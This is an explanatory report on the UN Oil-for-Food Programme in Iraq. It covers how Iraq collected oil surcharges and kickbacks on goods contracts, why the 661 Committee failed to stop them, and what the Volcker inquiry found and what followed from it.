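The Programme also had too few overseers for much of its duration. The committee's rules called for at least four, and in 1996 it appointed a Frenchman, a Russian, an American and a Norwegian. All but the Russian had resigned by June 1999, and the United States and China could not agree on replacements. For more than a year the only overseer was Alexandre Kramar, an economist who had worked for a Russian insurer of oil cargoes. Michel Tellings of the Netherlands and Morten Buur-Jensen of Denmark joined him in August 2000, when Iraq first asked for surcharges.

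### An example in cents per barrel

Suppose American refineries will pay $6.00 a barrel less than the West Texas price for Iraqi oil. In late April, SOMO persuades the overseers to accept a discount of $6.40 for May. On the day a tanker loads, West Texas crude costs $26.00, so the official price is $19.60. The company that holds the contract sells the oil to a refinery for $20.00 and makes 40 cents a barrel. If it pays Iraq a surcharge of 25 cents, it still has 15 cents to share with the trader who financed the cargo.

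Under retroactive pricing, the tanker loads before anyone has approved the discount. At the end of May, American and British officials see that refineries paid $6.00 below the benchmark. They accept a discount of $6.05, which leaves the company 5 cents a barrel, about what the overseers regard as a normal profit. A company that pays the same 25-cent surcharge now loses 20 cents a barrel.

| Cents per barrel | Price approved in advance | Retroactive price |
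|---|---|---|
| Refinery pays | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Escrow account receives | 1,960 | 1,995 |
| Buyer's margin | 40 | 5 |
| Surcharge paid to Iraq | 25 | 25 |
| Left for the buyer and trader | 15 | −20 |

An average cargo was about 1.5 million barrels. At the advance price, the escrow account would lose $600,000 on a cargo that size, of which Iraq would get $375,000 and the intermediaries $225,000. Under retroactive pricing, the intermediaries would lose $300,000 if they still paid the surcharge.

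The margin could also grow during the month if refineries became willing to pay more for Iraqi oil. SOMO could ask for a new formula when this happened, but it had little reason to. Between December 2000 and July 2001 it requested nineteen downward revisions and three upward ones.

### Oil for Iraq's friends

Iraq first used cheap oil to buy influence, and later to raise cash. In the Programme's first months it sold to almost anyone who could send a tanker, including BP, Shell and Chevron. From mid-1997, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee, SOMO also kept a list of "special" allocations for people and organisations that Iraq regarded as friends. The recipients included politicians, businessmen and campaigners against the sanctions, and in some countries members of both the governing party and the opposition. Benon Sevan, the head of OIP, also benefited.

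Most of these people knew nothing about selling oil. A little-known company would sign the contract for them and sell the cargo to an established trader above the official price, and the beneficiary would receive a commission. The inquiry assumed an average commission of 10 cents a barrel on about 1.3 billion barrels, or $130 million that should have gone to the escrow account.

From mid-1998 a council led by Vice-President Taha Yassin Ramadan decided who received oil. It refused direct allocations to American, British and Japanese companies and favoured those from Russia, France and China. Russian companies bought more than $19.3 billion of oil over the life of the Programme, nearly a third of the total. Yet 36 per cent of the oil went to the United States, because American buyers could get it through intermediaries.

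The 661 Committee could have made this trade much harder. Before the sanctions, SOMO had sold directly to refineries, and its standard contract still prohibited buyers from reselling the oil. In August 1996 Italy asked the committee whether resale was allowed. The chairman replied that the Council's resolution did not forbid it, and he did not mention SOMO's contract. A ban on resale would have excluded companies that had no refinery. A dishonest refinery could still have paid Iraq, but it had much more to lose if investigators caught it.

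In November 1998 the trade newsletter *Platts Oilgram News* warned that low prices and unknown buyers could lead to kickbacks. Maurice Lorenz, the American overseer who had recently retired, told the newsletter's reporter that Iraqi oil was selling below its market value. When OIP asked the remaining overseers for comment, Kramar dismissed the article as "groundless allegations". He later told the inquiry that David Chalmers, a Texas oilman who often pressed the overseers for lower prices, had told him the reporter was unreliable. In April 2005 American prosecutors charged Chalmers with taking part in a scheme to pay surcharges to Iraq.

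### From ten cents to fifty and back

Iraq first asked buyers for 10 cents a barrel in about August 2000, in the middle of a phase, and many refused. In early November the oil minister, Amer Rashid, asked the UN to let buyers pay €1.50 a barrel into an account that SOMO would choose. He said Iraq needed the money to run its oil industry. The United States, Britain and France rejected the idea.

Iraq then imposed a secret surcharge of 50 cents and proposed a low official price for December so that buyers could afford the surcharge. When Tellings visited Iraq that November, Rashid told him "we don't forget our friends", and Tellings received an invitation to dine with a senior SOMO official. He thought Rashid was offering him a bribe and declined.

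The overseers and the 661 Committee rejected the December price, and Iraq exported no oil for the first twelve days of the month. The overseers then agreed to a discounted price to win back refineries, so Iraq got part of what it wanted from the stoppage. On 15 December they notified all buyers that payments outside the escrow account were illegal.

Many regular customers stayed away. By 20 February 2001, according to the overseers, Iraq had given up at least 100 million barrels of exports, worth about $2.2 billion. That was nearly ten times what the surcharge ever earned, and Iraq lost those sales months before retroactive pricing began.

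In January 2001 Iraq lowered the surcharge it demanded to between 25 and 30 cents a barrel, and exports were almost back to normal by June. Four trading companies, Bayoil, Taurus, Glencore and Vitol, financed more than 60 per cent of the oil that Iraq sold in the phase that began in December 2000. They bought it mainly through other companies, some of them shell companies. Companies registered in Liechtenstein, which has little or no oil industry, bought a larger share of Iraq's oil in that phase than Russian companies did. The inquiry found that surcharges were paid on contracts financed by each of the four. All four denied knowingly paying Iraq.

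### Collecting the money

SOMO generally required payment within thirty days of loading, and companies that paid late could not load more oil unless a senior official made an exception. Most of the money went to banks in Jordan and Lebanon, often into accounts in the names of SOMO officials. Employees of Iraq's central bank later withdrew it in cash.

Buyers disguised the payments. A bank official advised Taurus to describe its transfers as "loading fees" instead of "commissions". Many contracts contained a clause declaring that the seller had paid no surcharge, and one of Bayoil's agents admitted writing such agreements after the event.

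In September 2005 the Independent Inquiry Committee broke the surcharges down as follows:

- Iraq charged 169 companies a total of $263 million.
- It received $228.8 million from 138 of them.
- The other 31 companies loaded oil without paying anything, and 90 paid only part of what they owed.
- Jordan National Bank took in $128.8 million and Fransabank in Lebanon $29.8 million.
- Iraq's embassy in Moscow collected $52.8 million in cash.

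In its final report a month later, the Independent Inquiry Committee gave the same total but linked the payments to the contracts of 139 companies, a difference of one from the earlier count. The inquiry warned that an agent or a later buyer may have paid without the named company's knowledge, so neither number is a count of companies that knowingly broke the sanctions.

### The reforms that the committee blocked

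All three overseers told the 661 Committee on 13 December 2000 that Iraq was demanding surcharges. Buur-Jensen said in February 2001 that many buyers' only equipment was a fax machine and a telephone. The French delegate added that, according to a reliable source, every customer had to pay a surcharge.

The overseers suggested that buyers should have to prove they had trading experience and about $100 million in assets. In March the United States, with British support, made a similar proposal that would have required every buyer to register again, show that it was creditworthy and pay a fee into the escrow account. Russia, China and France objected. The French delegate argued that the committee's rules did not let it interfere in how Iraq traded its oil, and the Russian delegate said there was no evidence of surcharges. Russian companies, some of them state-owned, were the largest buyers,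 but Russia did not report having asked them about surcharges.

France later said it could support the spirit of the American proposal if the committee also reviewed contracts on hold. The American holds on civilian goods therefore made it harder for the United States to win support on oil prices, even from a government that accepted that Iraq was taking surcharges.

Governments could be stricter with their own companies without the committee's permission. India registered only companies that owned refineries. Britain had registered about 100 of the 735 buyers on one list, but its officials said they could not remove a company without evidence of wrongdoing. By the end of 2002 the list had grown to 1,097 buyers from 88 countries, according to the UN Security Council.

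In August 2001 Britain agreed to approve prices for only ten days at a time, which would have given the market less time to move away from the formula. Russia and China objected and also rejected a compromise of fifteen days. The Russian delegate argued that the sanctions were directed at Iraq and gave the committee no right to limit companies' profits. This was a fair reading of the sanctions, but as the British delegate replied, the committee had to secure a fair price for the oil, and any excess profit came out of the escrow account.

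The committee's chairman referred the deadlock to the Security Council on 13 September, and the Council heard the overseers on 24 September. They said buyers' margins had rarely fallen below 30 cents since December, although 5 cents was normal and the buyers took almost no risk. The Council agreed only that the overseers should report the margin every week. France suggested replacing the consensus rule with majority voting, but no other member took up the idea.

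### Pricing after loading

Russia had been able to block these reforms because the 661 Committee acted only by consensus. In October 2001, at the suggestion of one of the overseers, the United States and Britain began using the same rule to hold each of SOMO's price proposals until the end of the month. They then approved the proposal only if it matched actual market prices. Iraq could continue to load tankers in the meantime. They did this mainly for cargoes to Europe and the United States at first, and extended it to the Far East in May 2002.

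Russia and China protested. France considered the method a "good basis" but still wanted prices approved every fifteen days. SOMO complained that buyers did not know what they would have to pay and that some had withdrawn their tankers. SOMO had an interest in saying so, but the uncertainty was real, because honest traders could also lose money if they resold a cargo at a fixed price before the end of the month.

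Retroactive pricing did reduce the margin. In the inquiry's price comparison, Basrah Light, an Iraqi crude, sold for over $4 a barrel less than Mars, a similar crude, in April 2001. After retroactive pricing began, the gap fell to as little as $1 or $2, some of which is explained by differences in quality and delivery. Iraq eventually lowered its surcharge to 15 cents a barrel, still three times the profit the overseers considered normal.

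Exports, however, fell sharply from December 2001. Companies with SOMO contracts did not have to load the oil, and the overseers told the committee in March 2002 that companies did not load it if they could not earn 30 to 45 cents a barrel. By August exports were below 1 million barrels a day, compared with the 2.1 million the overseers thought sustainable. Surcharge income also fell, because fewer tankers came.

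Russia and China blamed retroactive pricing for the collapse, while the United States and Britain blamed the surcharge. In the summer of 2002, Britain proposed a compromise that would have let established companies have their prices approved in advance if they promised to load all the oil they had contracted for. This would have spared refineries the uncertainty while leaving shell companies exposed to it. The Chinese delegate found the plan too strict and quoted a proverb that a river that is too clean has no fish. The committee did not adopt the plan.

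On 19 August 2002 Russia finally acknowledged the surcharges in the committee. Its delegate said that Iraq would abolish them if the committee ended retroactive pricing and allowed Iraq cash from the escrow account to maintain its oil industry. The Secretary-General had already proposed such a cash scheme in June 2001, and OIP was still waiting for Iraq's reply, as the UN Security Council noted. The committee did not agree to either condition, but Iraq dropped the surcharges in September anyway.

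Later events support the American and British explanation. Retroactive pricing continued until the end of the Programme, but exports rose about eightfold between the first week of September and the middle of October, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee. Buyers evidently accepted retroactive pricing once they no longer had to pay Iraq as well. Fear of a war may have encouraged some of them to buy early, so the comparison is imperfect.

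### What the dispute cost

The figures below, in millions of barrels, come from the production and sales data that the inquiry compiled:

| Year | Total production | Sold through the Programme | Available for sale outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 952 | 704 | 105 |
| 2001 | 944 | 620 | 151 |
| 2002 | 813 | 462 | 152 |

Iraq mostly produced less oil in 2002. It did not divert the missing oil to its illegal customers, since the amount available to them hardly changed. The country could sell the unproduced oil later, but the ministries and UN agencies that needed money for food, medicine and repairs could not spend the proceeds in 2002.

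Programme sales were 158 million barrels lower in 2002 than in 2001. At the 2002 average price of about $24 a barrel, the escrow account received roughly $3.8 billion less than it would have if sales had held steady. About $1.3 billion of this was lost in the weeks in spring 2002 when Iraq stopped exports in protest over Israel. Of the remaining $2.5 billion, about $1.8 billion would have paid for civilian goods across Iraq. This estimate is probably too low, because the surcharge dispute had already reduced exports in early 2001, which lowers the baseline.

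The direct gain was much smaller. Even if retroactive pricing had recovered 35 cents on every barrel sold in 2002, the escrow account would have gained only about $160 million. The policy was an expensive way to end the surcharge. Iraq bears most of the blame, since it could have abolished the surcharge at any time and recovered its customers, as it did that autumn. Russia, China and France share responsibility because they rejected cheaper remedies in March 2001, when the committee could still have screened out the shell companies without putting refineries at risk.

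## How did the kickbacks on goods contracts work, and why were they not stopped?

Iraq collected nearly seven times as much in kickbacks from the companies that sold it goods as it did from surcharges on oil. Suppliers raised their prices, the UN paid the higher price from the escrow account, and the suppliers passed the difference to Baghdad. By 2001 OIP knew in some detail how this worked, but it kept much of its evidence from the 661 Committee. The United States and Britain had their own suspicions and could have held many of the contracts, but almost all their holds were on goods with a possible military use.

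### From a transport charge to a ten per cent fee

In June 1999 Iraq began charging suppliers for moving their goods inland. The Iraqi State Company for Water Transport, a government body that oversaw the ports, collected the money. The charge resembled an ordinary business expense, since haulage does cost something, but it let Iraq receive cash from suppliers outside the escrow account.

On 3 August 2000 Vice-President Taha Yassin Ramadan ordered the ministries to inflate contract prices and obtain the largest possible side payments. In practice this usually meant a 10 per cent fee, which Iraq called payment for "after-sales service". The Ministry of Trade charged it too, although it mostly bought food.

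Suppose the Swedish pumps from the earlier example are worth $1,000,000. The ministry and the manufacturer sign a $1,100,000 contract, which goes to the Swedish mission and then to OIP. They also sign a side agreement, which the UN does not see, requiring the manufacturer to pay $100,000 into an account that Iraq chose, perhaps in Jordan.

| | Honest contract | Contract with a kickback |
|---|---|---|
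| Price that the UN approves | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Payment from the escrow account | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Payment by the manufacturer to Iraq | $0 | $100,000 |
| Left for the manufacturer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The customs expert at OIP might notice that the price is 10 per cent above that of earlier pumps, but better materials or higher freight costs could explain the gap. Once most suppliers were paying the fee, the earlier contracts that the experts used for comparison included it too. At the border, Cotecna's inspector finds no pumps missing, and BNP pays the contract price. The manufacturer loses no money and would probably lose the sale if it complained. The escrow account is left with $100,000 less to spend on civilian goods.

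Iraq also had other ways to collect kickbacks. Japanese officials learned in late 2000 that Iraq had asked one exporter to sell its goods to a company in Dubai, which would then sign a contract with Iraq that included the extra 10 per cent. They also heard that Iraq was steering cargoes to its port of Umm Qasr, where fees were about 7 to 10 per cent higher than at Aqaba in Jordan. One ministry added a "tender fee" that averaged 0.3 per cent.

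### How firm are the estimates?

The Independent Inquiry Committee had payment records for less than a fifth of the $1.06 billion in after-sales-service fees. It based its estimate on 6,786 contracts, worth $13.8 billion, that Iraq had signed after August 2000 and whose goods had arrived by July 2003. Iraqi records showed fees of $553 million on 3,499 of these contracts. The inquiry applied the average rate to the other 3,287, worth $7.9 billion, which added $732 million. (This figure is correct only if the rate applies to the price before the fee, as in the pump example.) It then deducted about 16 per cent for fees that Iraq had failed to collect.

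The 10 per cent rate is well supported. The inquiry had more than 1,600 side agreements, and Iraqi officials who had collected the fees gave a similar total. The collection rate is less certain because the payment records may have omitted suppliers that never paid. It is still plausible, since SOMO collected 87 per cent of the surcharges it demanded on oil, and its records were much more complete.

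The $527 million estimate for transport fees has the opposite weakness, because the total it was drawn from is well documented but the transport share is not. Bank statements show that the water transport company received $919 million in kickbacks between 1999 and 2003, but they did not separate transport fees from after-sales-service fees. The inquiry took the proportions from two other Iraqi documents, which seemed to cover only part of the money, and applied them to the whole. It also did not deduct real haulage costs, so some of the $527 million may have paid for lorries that did carry goods inland.

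According to Frontline, an Indian magazine, the final report found that 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Iraq had made such payments. They came from 66 countries, Dawn reported.

The escrow account probably lost more than Iraq gained. The Independent Inquiry Committee compared what Iraq paid for one bulk commodity with the market price plus sea freight, in dollars per tonne:

| Phase | Expected price | Price Iraq paid | Difference |
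|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 170 | 4% |
| 5 | 111 | 127 | 14% |
| 6 (transport fee begins) | 108 | 138 | 28% |
| 8 (ten per cent fee begins) | 106 | 172 | 62% |
| 10 | 114 | 199 | 75% |
| 13 | 133 | 293 | 120% |

The two fees are too small to explain the differences in the later phases. The inquiry was unsure of the reason but suggested that Iraq may have overpaid to keep suppliers who were uneasy about the kickbacks. If so, each dollar that reached Baghdad cost the Programme considerably more than a dollar. However, this evidence covers only one commodity, and its price may not have been typical.

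### AWB, the largest payer

AWB, the former Australian Wheat Board, paid more in kickbacks than any other company. It held a monopoly on Australia's bulk wheat exports and sold Iraq more than $2 billion of wheat through the Programme. From 1999 it paid "trucking fees" to Alia, a Jordanian company partly owned by Iraq's transport ministry. Alia did not transport the wheat, but passed the money on to Iraq. AWB added the fees to its price per tonne, so the money came from the escrow account.

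The final report of the Independent Inquiry Committee put AWB's payments at $221.7 million, about one-seventh of all the kickbacks. AWB maintained that it had not known where the money went, but an Australian royal commission rejected that account in 2006. *Volcker 5.0* (2005), a commentary on the report, listed other large companies the inquiry had named, including Daewoo of South Korea and the Scottish engineering group Weir. The inquiry also named Volvo, which denied paying, and Siemens, which said it could not confirm the allegation.

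OIP had nearly discovered AWB's payments early on. In December 1999 the Canadian mission asked about a demand that the Canadian Wheat Board deposit $700,000 in a Jordanian bank to cover transport inside Iraq. John Almstrom, who headed contracts processing at OIP, replied that all payments had to go through the escrow account. The Canadians had heard that the Australians were already paying such a fee. OIP asked the Australian mission about this, AWB denied it, and OIP did not pursue the matter.

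The green list soon made detection less likely, because a wheat contract no longer had to go to Washington or London for review.

### Who knew, and when?

The first warning came less than a year after oil sales began. In November 1997 *Al-Hayat*, an Arabic newspaper published in London, reported that Iraqi agents in Jordan were demanding up to 10 per cent from companies that wanted to sell medicines. The agents knew the details of applications that the companies had sent only to the Iraqi health ministry. No deals followed, because the companies insisted on receiving import permits first.

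Governments raised the issue publicly two years later. In November 1999 Peter Burleigh, the deputy American ambassador, told journalists that the United States was holding some contracts because the suppliers paid percentages to Iraqi officials. *Platts Oilgram News* reported similar accusations from the United States and Britain. In March 2000 James Cunningham, Burleigh's successor, told the Security Council that kickbacks and other abuses were "well documented". This was an exaggeration. American officials later told the Independent Inquiry Committee that they had only anecdotes and occasional intelligence, and that Burleigh had given no details because he had none. No other member responded to Cunningham's claim about kickbacks.

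Other governments had better evidence. A Japanese company told its government in November 1999 that Iraq was asking for 10 per cent, on instructions from Ramadan's office. A year later Iraq's trade minister openly asked exhibitors at a Baghdad trade fair to pay 10 per cent into Iraqi accounts abroad. French officials told him this was illegal and warned the French companies there. But the 661 Committee did not hear about the trade fair when it first discussed kickbacks, on 13 December 2000. At that meeting, Britain said it had heard of a 3 per cent "import tax".

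Over the next three months Britain and the United States repeatedly asked OIP what it knew. On 1 February 2001 Farid Zarif, Almstrom's successor, answered that OIP had received no "formal complaints from any permanent mission". The word "formal" may have made this technically true, but it was misleading, because OIP already had complaints, some in writing, and the Canadian mission had asked about the Jordanian account little more than a year earlier.

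### The proposals and the fifteen contracts

In March 2001, with British support, the United States made four modest proposals:

- The 661 Committee would ask governments to tell their companies that kickbacks were illegal and that anyone who paid them would get no more contracts.
- Each letter approving a contract would repeat the ban and remind governments of their duty to enforce it.
- The committee would issue a press release.
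- OIP would explain the rule in its briefings and on its website.

None of these proposals required anyone to investigate a company. The committee discussed them briefly at two informal meetings, where France and Russia said they were waiting for instructions from their capitals. The inquiry found no record that either government ever answered, although a French official later said France had supported the whole plan. The committee adopted none of the proposals and did not return to the subject in the about thirty formal meetings it held between then and the war.

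On 9 April 2001 Britain also sent OIP a list of fifteen specific contracts with suppliers in ten countries. Six openly included after-sales-service fees, and one supplier had explained that a charge for production costs was "in essence" a surcharge. Britain wrote that it had let most of these contracts through without a hold because of the humanitarian need for the goods, and that it was surprised OIP had circulated them at all. It asked OIP to make Iraq stop the practice. According to a British official, OIP acknowledged it but insisted it could do nothing.

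Fourteen of the fifteen contracts were approved, and suppliers delivered on eleven. The inquiry later found that Iraq had charged a kickback on ten of those eleven and collected on at least seven. Britain had thus identified real cases just by reading the payment clauses. The official said Britain did not share the list with the other members because it expected the matter to become "yet another agenda item in limbo".

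### Seventy warnings and one hold

During 2001 and 2002 OIP's customs experts reported to the committee that prices seemed high in at least seventy applications. Iraq charged kickbacks on at least forty-five of these, worth about $9.2 million. Suppliers' explanations should have raised more questions. One company justified its price partly by citing "[b]etter negotiation with the client".

The United States placed holds on 33 of the seventy contracts, but only one of the seventy appears to have been held because of its price. That contract was for CD-ROMs, which were reasonably priced, but the supplier had listed high charges for delivery and after-sales service separately. The United States gave other reasons for holding the remaining 32. One American official said that price was sometimes a second concern behind a dual-use objection, so the official reasons may understate how often price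 mattered.

After the war, UN officials cited the seventy reports to show that OIP had warned the committee, and Joy Gordon used them in *Harper's* in 2004 to argue that the United States had ignored the warnings. Both overstated the case. OIP itself approved at least 28 of the seventy contracts, under the green list or after the reform of 2002, and members could not reverse those approvals. The reports also covered only a small share of the thousands of contracts on which Iraq charged the fee. Darko Mocibob of OIP explained that his colleagues wrote "pricing concern" when they feared a kickback, because they did not want to make accusations without hard evidence. A diplomat who read that a price "appears higher" might not have known that the expert suspected a kickback.

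### Were the excuses good ones?

Officials' most common explanation to the inquiry was that they had lacked proof. This was partly true of the 661 Committee, since few of its members had seen a side agreement. It was not true of OIP, because some suppliers and missions had given it copies of such agreements, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee. By October 2001 Felicity Johnston, the chief customs expert, was convinced that Iraq was taking kickbacks "left, right and center". She took specific cases to Zarif and to Benon Sevan, the head of OIP, and urged them to act. Sevan maintained that there was no hard evidence and refused to pass on what OIP had.

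Sevan also argued that investigating violations was outside OIP's remit. A UN spokesman correctly said in 2001 that only governments could search a company's offices or seize its bank records. But Zarif himself later said OIP should have gathered information, checked it with the company and its mission, and sent the committee a written report. None of that required special powers. Kofi Annan said he had told Sevan to be open with the committee, but he did not check whether Sevan had done so, and his regular reports to the Council never mentioned the kickbacks.

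The legal objection was stronger. In April 2001 Johnston told the committee that most humanitarian contracts included some payment for transport inside Iraq, often to companies that might have links to the government. The UN's lawyers, as she understood them, considered these payments permissible, but the letter proposed by the Americans would have banned them. She warned that imports of food and other goods "might well come to a halt". This was a good reason to rewrite that part of the letter but not to drop the other proposals, and it did not apply to the after-sales fee. The lawyers' advice also seems hard to reconcile with what Almstrom had told the Canadians in 1999.

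The committee did not act collectively because its members were politically divided. American officials said that Russia dismissed the allegations whenever they came up, and the inquiry had information that China regarded kickbacks as a private matter between Iraq and its suppliers. One American described two blocs that "cancelled each other out". But any one government could place a hold, so where contracts still went to the committee, the United States or Britain could have stopped any of them over its price, even if Russia disagreed.

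The United States and Britain chose not to hold contracts over price, mainly because they were looking for weapons and were already being criticized for their dual-use holds. The British mission told the inquiry that it was "politically impossible" to sustain a hold on price alone without OIP's support. John Ruggie, the former UN adviser, suggested that the two governments "held their noses" about prices to protect the sanctions. There was also a humanitarian reason not to block these contracts, since a hold on overpriced medicine would have left patients without it.

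This is the most convincing of the explanations, but it does not make the choice sound. As the inquiry pointed out, cash from kickbacks could have bought smuggled weapons more dangerous than the goods on hold. The two governments could also have taken a less drastic step than holding the goods, by asking OIP to approve a contract only after the supplier had removed the fee. A similar method worked in 2003.

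### Removing the fee in 2003

After the invasion, the Security Council authorised the Secretary-General to renegotiate unfulfilled contracts. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led administration of Iraq, learned from Iraqi trade officials that most or all contracts since the eighth phase, in the second half of 2000, included the after-sales fee. On 5 July 2003 it asked the UN to have suppliers deduct the fee.

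Some companies objected to losing 10 per cent, which slowed the amendment of contracts. By 23 October UN agencies had sent in 1,453 amended contracts, less than half of the 3,182 that the authorities wanted to keep. When the Programme ended on 21 November, only 251 remained unsettled, according to Robin Raphel, who had advised the trade ministry for the occupation authority. At least nine of the seventy contracts that OIP had earlier flagged went through after the war at prices about 10 per cent lower. By then the committee's members no longer denied that the fees existed. Russia asked only what would happen to disputes still open at the handover.

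The deduction probably left much of the overpricing in place. In September 2003 two Pentagon audit agencies reported potential overpricing in at least 48 per cent of a sample of 759 approved contracts. The excess was $656 million on contracts worth $3.1 billion, or about 21 per cent, roughly twice the usual fee. The problem was most common in food, where 87 per cent of contracts seemed overpriced.

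## What did the Volcker inquiry establish, and what followed from it?

The Volcker inquiry showed how Iraq took illicit payments on both its oil sales and its import contracts under the Programme, and found that Benon Sevan, the head of OIP, had profited from Iraqi oil sales. It also blamed the Secretary-General and the Security Council for poor supervision. It had no power to punish anyone, so the consequences depended on national governments. American authorities collected the most money, British and French courts convicted a few companies, and Russia and China did almost nothing. The UN adopted weaker versions of several reforms the inquiry had proposed.

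### An inquiry without subpoenas

In January 2004 the Baghdad newspaper *Al-Mada* printed a list of about 270 people and organisations, including Sevan, that it said had received oil from Saddam Hussein's government. That April Kofi Annan appointed three people to investigate: Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Goldstone, a South African judge who had been chief prosecutor of the war crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda; and Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor who chaired the OECD's working group on foreign bribery. On 21 April the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1538, which welcomed the inquiry and called on all states to cooperate with it.

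The resolution gave the inquiry political support but no power to compel testimony. Annan could discipline UN employees who refused to help, but companies, banks and former officials could decline. "We are a fact-finding body, not a law enforcement agency," Volcker told reporters, according to UPI's *Inquiry accuses former U.N. oil-food chief* (2005).

The Independent Inquiry Committee reported that by September 2005 its staff of more than 75, from 28 countries, had conducted over 1,100 interviews and collected twelve million pages of documents. Most of the pages came from the UN, and about half a million came from governments and private sources. The investigators also obtained records from about thirty financial institutions in seven countries.

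Governments decided for themselves how much to help the inquiry. France and Britain granted its requests promptly, and Swiss, Italian and French investigators shared what they had. Russia and China let it interview some officials, but handed over no documents and would not make staff of their state-owned companies available. The US State Department provided many documents and witnesses but refused to help investigate smuggling, limiting what the inquiry could learn about trade that Washington had tolerated. The Justice Department refused to cooperate at all, while the Manhattan district attorney, a local prosecutor, helped a great deal.

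The inquiry's best evidence came from the archives of Saddam Hussein's fallen government. Iraq's new leaders opened the files of SOMO, the oil ministry and many other ministries, and found witnesses for the investigators despite the violence. The inquiry also interviewed some of Saddam's former ministers in detention. The UN's twelve million pages lacked this evidence because Iraq and its customers had kept the illicit payments out of the documents they sent to New York. If Saddam had stayed in power, the inquiry might have found some side agreements and bank transfers, but not the ledgers that showed what each company owed.

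These ledgers were mostly reliable, because Iraqi officials kept them to collect debts and did not expect outsiders to read them, and bank records often confirmed the payments. They were much weaker evidence of what a company's directors abroad knew, since an agent could have paid on the company's behalf.

The inquiry took several precautions against unfair findings. A staff member who had not worked on a passage checked each factual statement in it against the source. Before criticising a person or company that had agreed to an interview, the inquiry disclosed the proposed finding and invited a reply, in writing or at a meeting. Those who had refused an interview might receive a warning, but they could not see the evidence. The final report printed more than 40 replies, including some from recipients of oil such as the British politician George Galloway and companies such as Glencore, Siemens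 and AWB.

The inquiry withheld the names of most Iraqi witnesses for their safety, and it identified diplomats only by country because their governments usually insisted on it. Readers therefore cannot check all the evidence, and it is hard to judge the motives of many people who described what happened inside the 661 Committee.

### The five reports

The inquiry published five main reports in 2005:

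| Date | Main subject | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | The choice of the bank and inspectors in 1996; Sevan's dealings with Iraq | UN officials broke procurement rules, and Sevan had a serious conflict of interest |
| 29 March | Cotecna's contract and Kojo Annan | No evidence that Kofi Annan influenced the award |
| 8 August | Sevan and Alexander Yakovlev, a UN procurement officer | Sevan took money from oil sales, and Yakovlev asked for a bribe |
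| 7 September | Management of the Programme | The Secretariat and the Security Council both failed to control it |
| 27 October | Oil buyers, suppliers, the bank and the inspectors | Iraq received illicit payments on the contracts of more than 2,000 companies |

### Sevan, Yakovlev and the attempt to buy influence

Sevan had asked Iraqi officials to allocate oil to African Middle East Petroleum, a small trading company. The inquiry's first report called this conduct "ethically improper" (Hibbitts, *UN Oil-for-Food inquiry interim report*, 2005). By August the investigators had traced part of the proceeds to a Swiss bank account controlled by Fred Nadler, a brother-in-law of former Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali. The inquiry concluded that Sevan had received $147,184, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Blow to UN as official accused of oil graft* (2005).

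Sevan denied this. He had earlier told investigators that the cash in his accounts was a gift from an elderly aunt in Cyprus. He resigned the day before the August report appeared.

The sum was tiny compared with the $64.2 billion that passed through the escrow account. It matters because Iraq was doing Sevan favours from 1998 to 2001, when he was also keeping the 661 Committee from seeing evidence of kickbacks. The favours gave him a reason to stay silent, but the inquiry did not prove that they caused his silence, and some of his colleagues were also reluctant to accuse Iraq.

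Yakovlev's case had less to do with Iraq. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Third Interim Report* (2005) found that he had solicited a bribe in connection with a Programme contract. According to a transcript published by Fox News (2005), Volcker added that Yakovlev had apparently taken bribes from other UN contractors. Yakovlev pleaded guilty in New York on the day the report appeared. His case suggests that the weaknesses in UN procurement went beyond the Programme.

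Iraq had also tried to bribe Boutros-Ghali during the 1996 negotiations over the Programme. According to the inquiry's summary, ReliefWeb's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, Iraq paid well over $1 million to two intermediaries, the Iraqi-American businessman Samir Vincent and the Korean lobbyist Tongsun Park. The inquiry reviewed Boutros-Ghali's bank accounts and found no evidence that he had received or agreed to take any of the money. In 1997 Park used $1 million in Iraqi cash to buy shares in a company controlled by the family of Maurice Strong, an adviser to Annan. The inquiry found no sign that Strong had been involved in Iraqi affairs.

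### Annan and the Security Council

The inquiry criticised Kofi Annan as a manager but did not accuse him of corruption. He had delegated the Programme to his deputy, Louise Fréchette, without making her duties clear or checking on her work, and neither of them supervised Sevan properly. Fréchette acknowledged that she was responsible for making sure the Secretary-General's regular reports to the Council were complete, but none of the reports mentioned the kickbacks.

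In September the inquiry returned to whether Annan had known about Cotecna's bid. A memorandum of 4 December 1998 had come to light in which Michael Wilson of Cotecna described "discussions" with the "SG and his entourage". No witness supported this account, and Wilson disowned it. Telephone records showed that Kojo Annan had called both his father and the UN procurement department that autumn, but not that he had discussed the bid with his father. The inquiry kept its earlier finding that the evidence was "not reasonably sufficient" to show that the Secretary-General knew, which left the question open.

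The destruction of files made the inquiry's work harder. On 22 April 2004, the day after the Council adopted resolution 1538, Annan's chief of staff, Iqbal Riza, approved the shredding of three years of his office's files. He said they were only copies. The inquiry judged that he had acted imprudently, and nobody can now check what the files contained.

The Independent Inquiry Committee made "no formal findings" about the Security Council, although it believed that the Council had failed to define the Programme's policies and responsibilities clearly. Volcker was more openly critical in person, telling the Council that its members shared the blame with the Secretariat, as reported in UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005). After the final report, he said that "the politicization of the process" stood out, according to the UN.

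The inquiry's formal findings are lopsided. They name Annan, Fréchette and Sevan but no ambassador or foreign minister, although more than four-fifths of Iraq's illicit income came from trade that Council members had knowingly tolerated. One reason for the omission is that the terms of reference covered the conduct of UN officials and contractors but did not mention that of governments.

The inquiry was also right to treat auditing as important. The UN's external auditors spent about $1 million on the Programme, an average of $110,000 per audit, and found no fraud. The UN's internal investigators had 34 staff to cover the whole organisation by 2005, and Sevan had refused their requests for more money and people. The inquiry also estimated that the UN had overpaid its agencies by nearly $49 million for work they did after the invasion, and asked the agencies to return up to $50 million.

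### Was the count of companies fair?

The inquiry's last report linked illicit payments to the contracts of 2,253 suppliers (62 per cent of the total) and 139 oil buyers (56 per cent). Dawn reported that nearly half of about 4,500 companies had paid, but the inquiry counted only 3,862 companies with contracts, even if none was both a supplier and an oil buyer.

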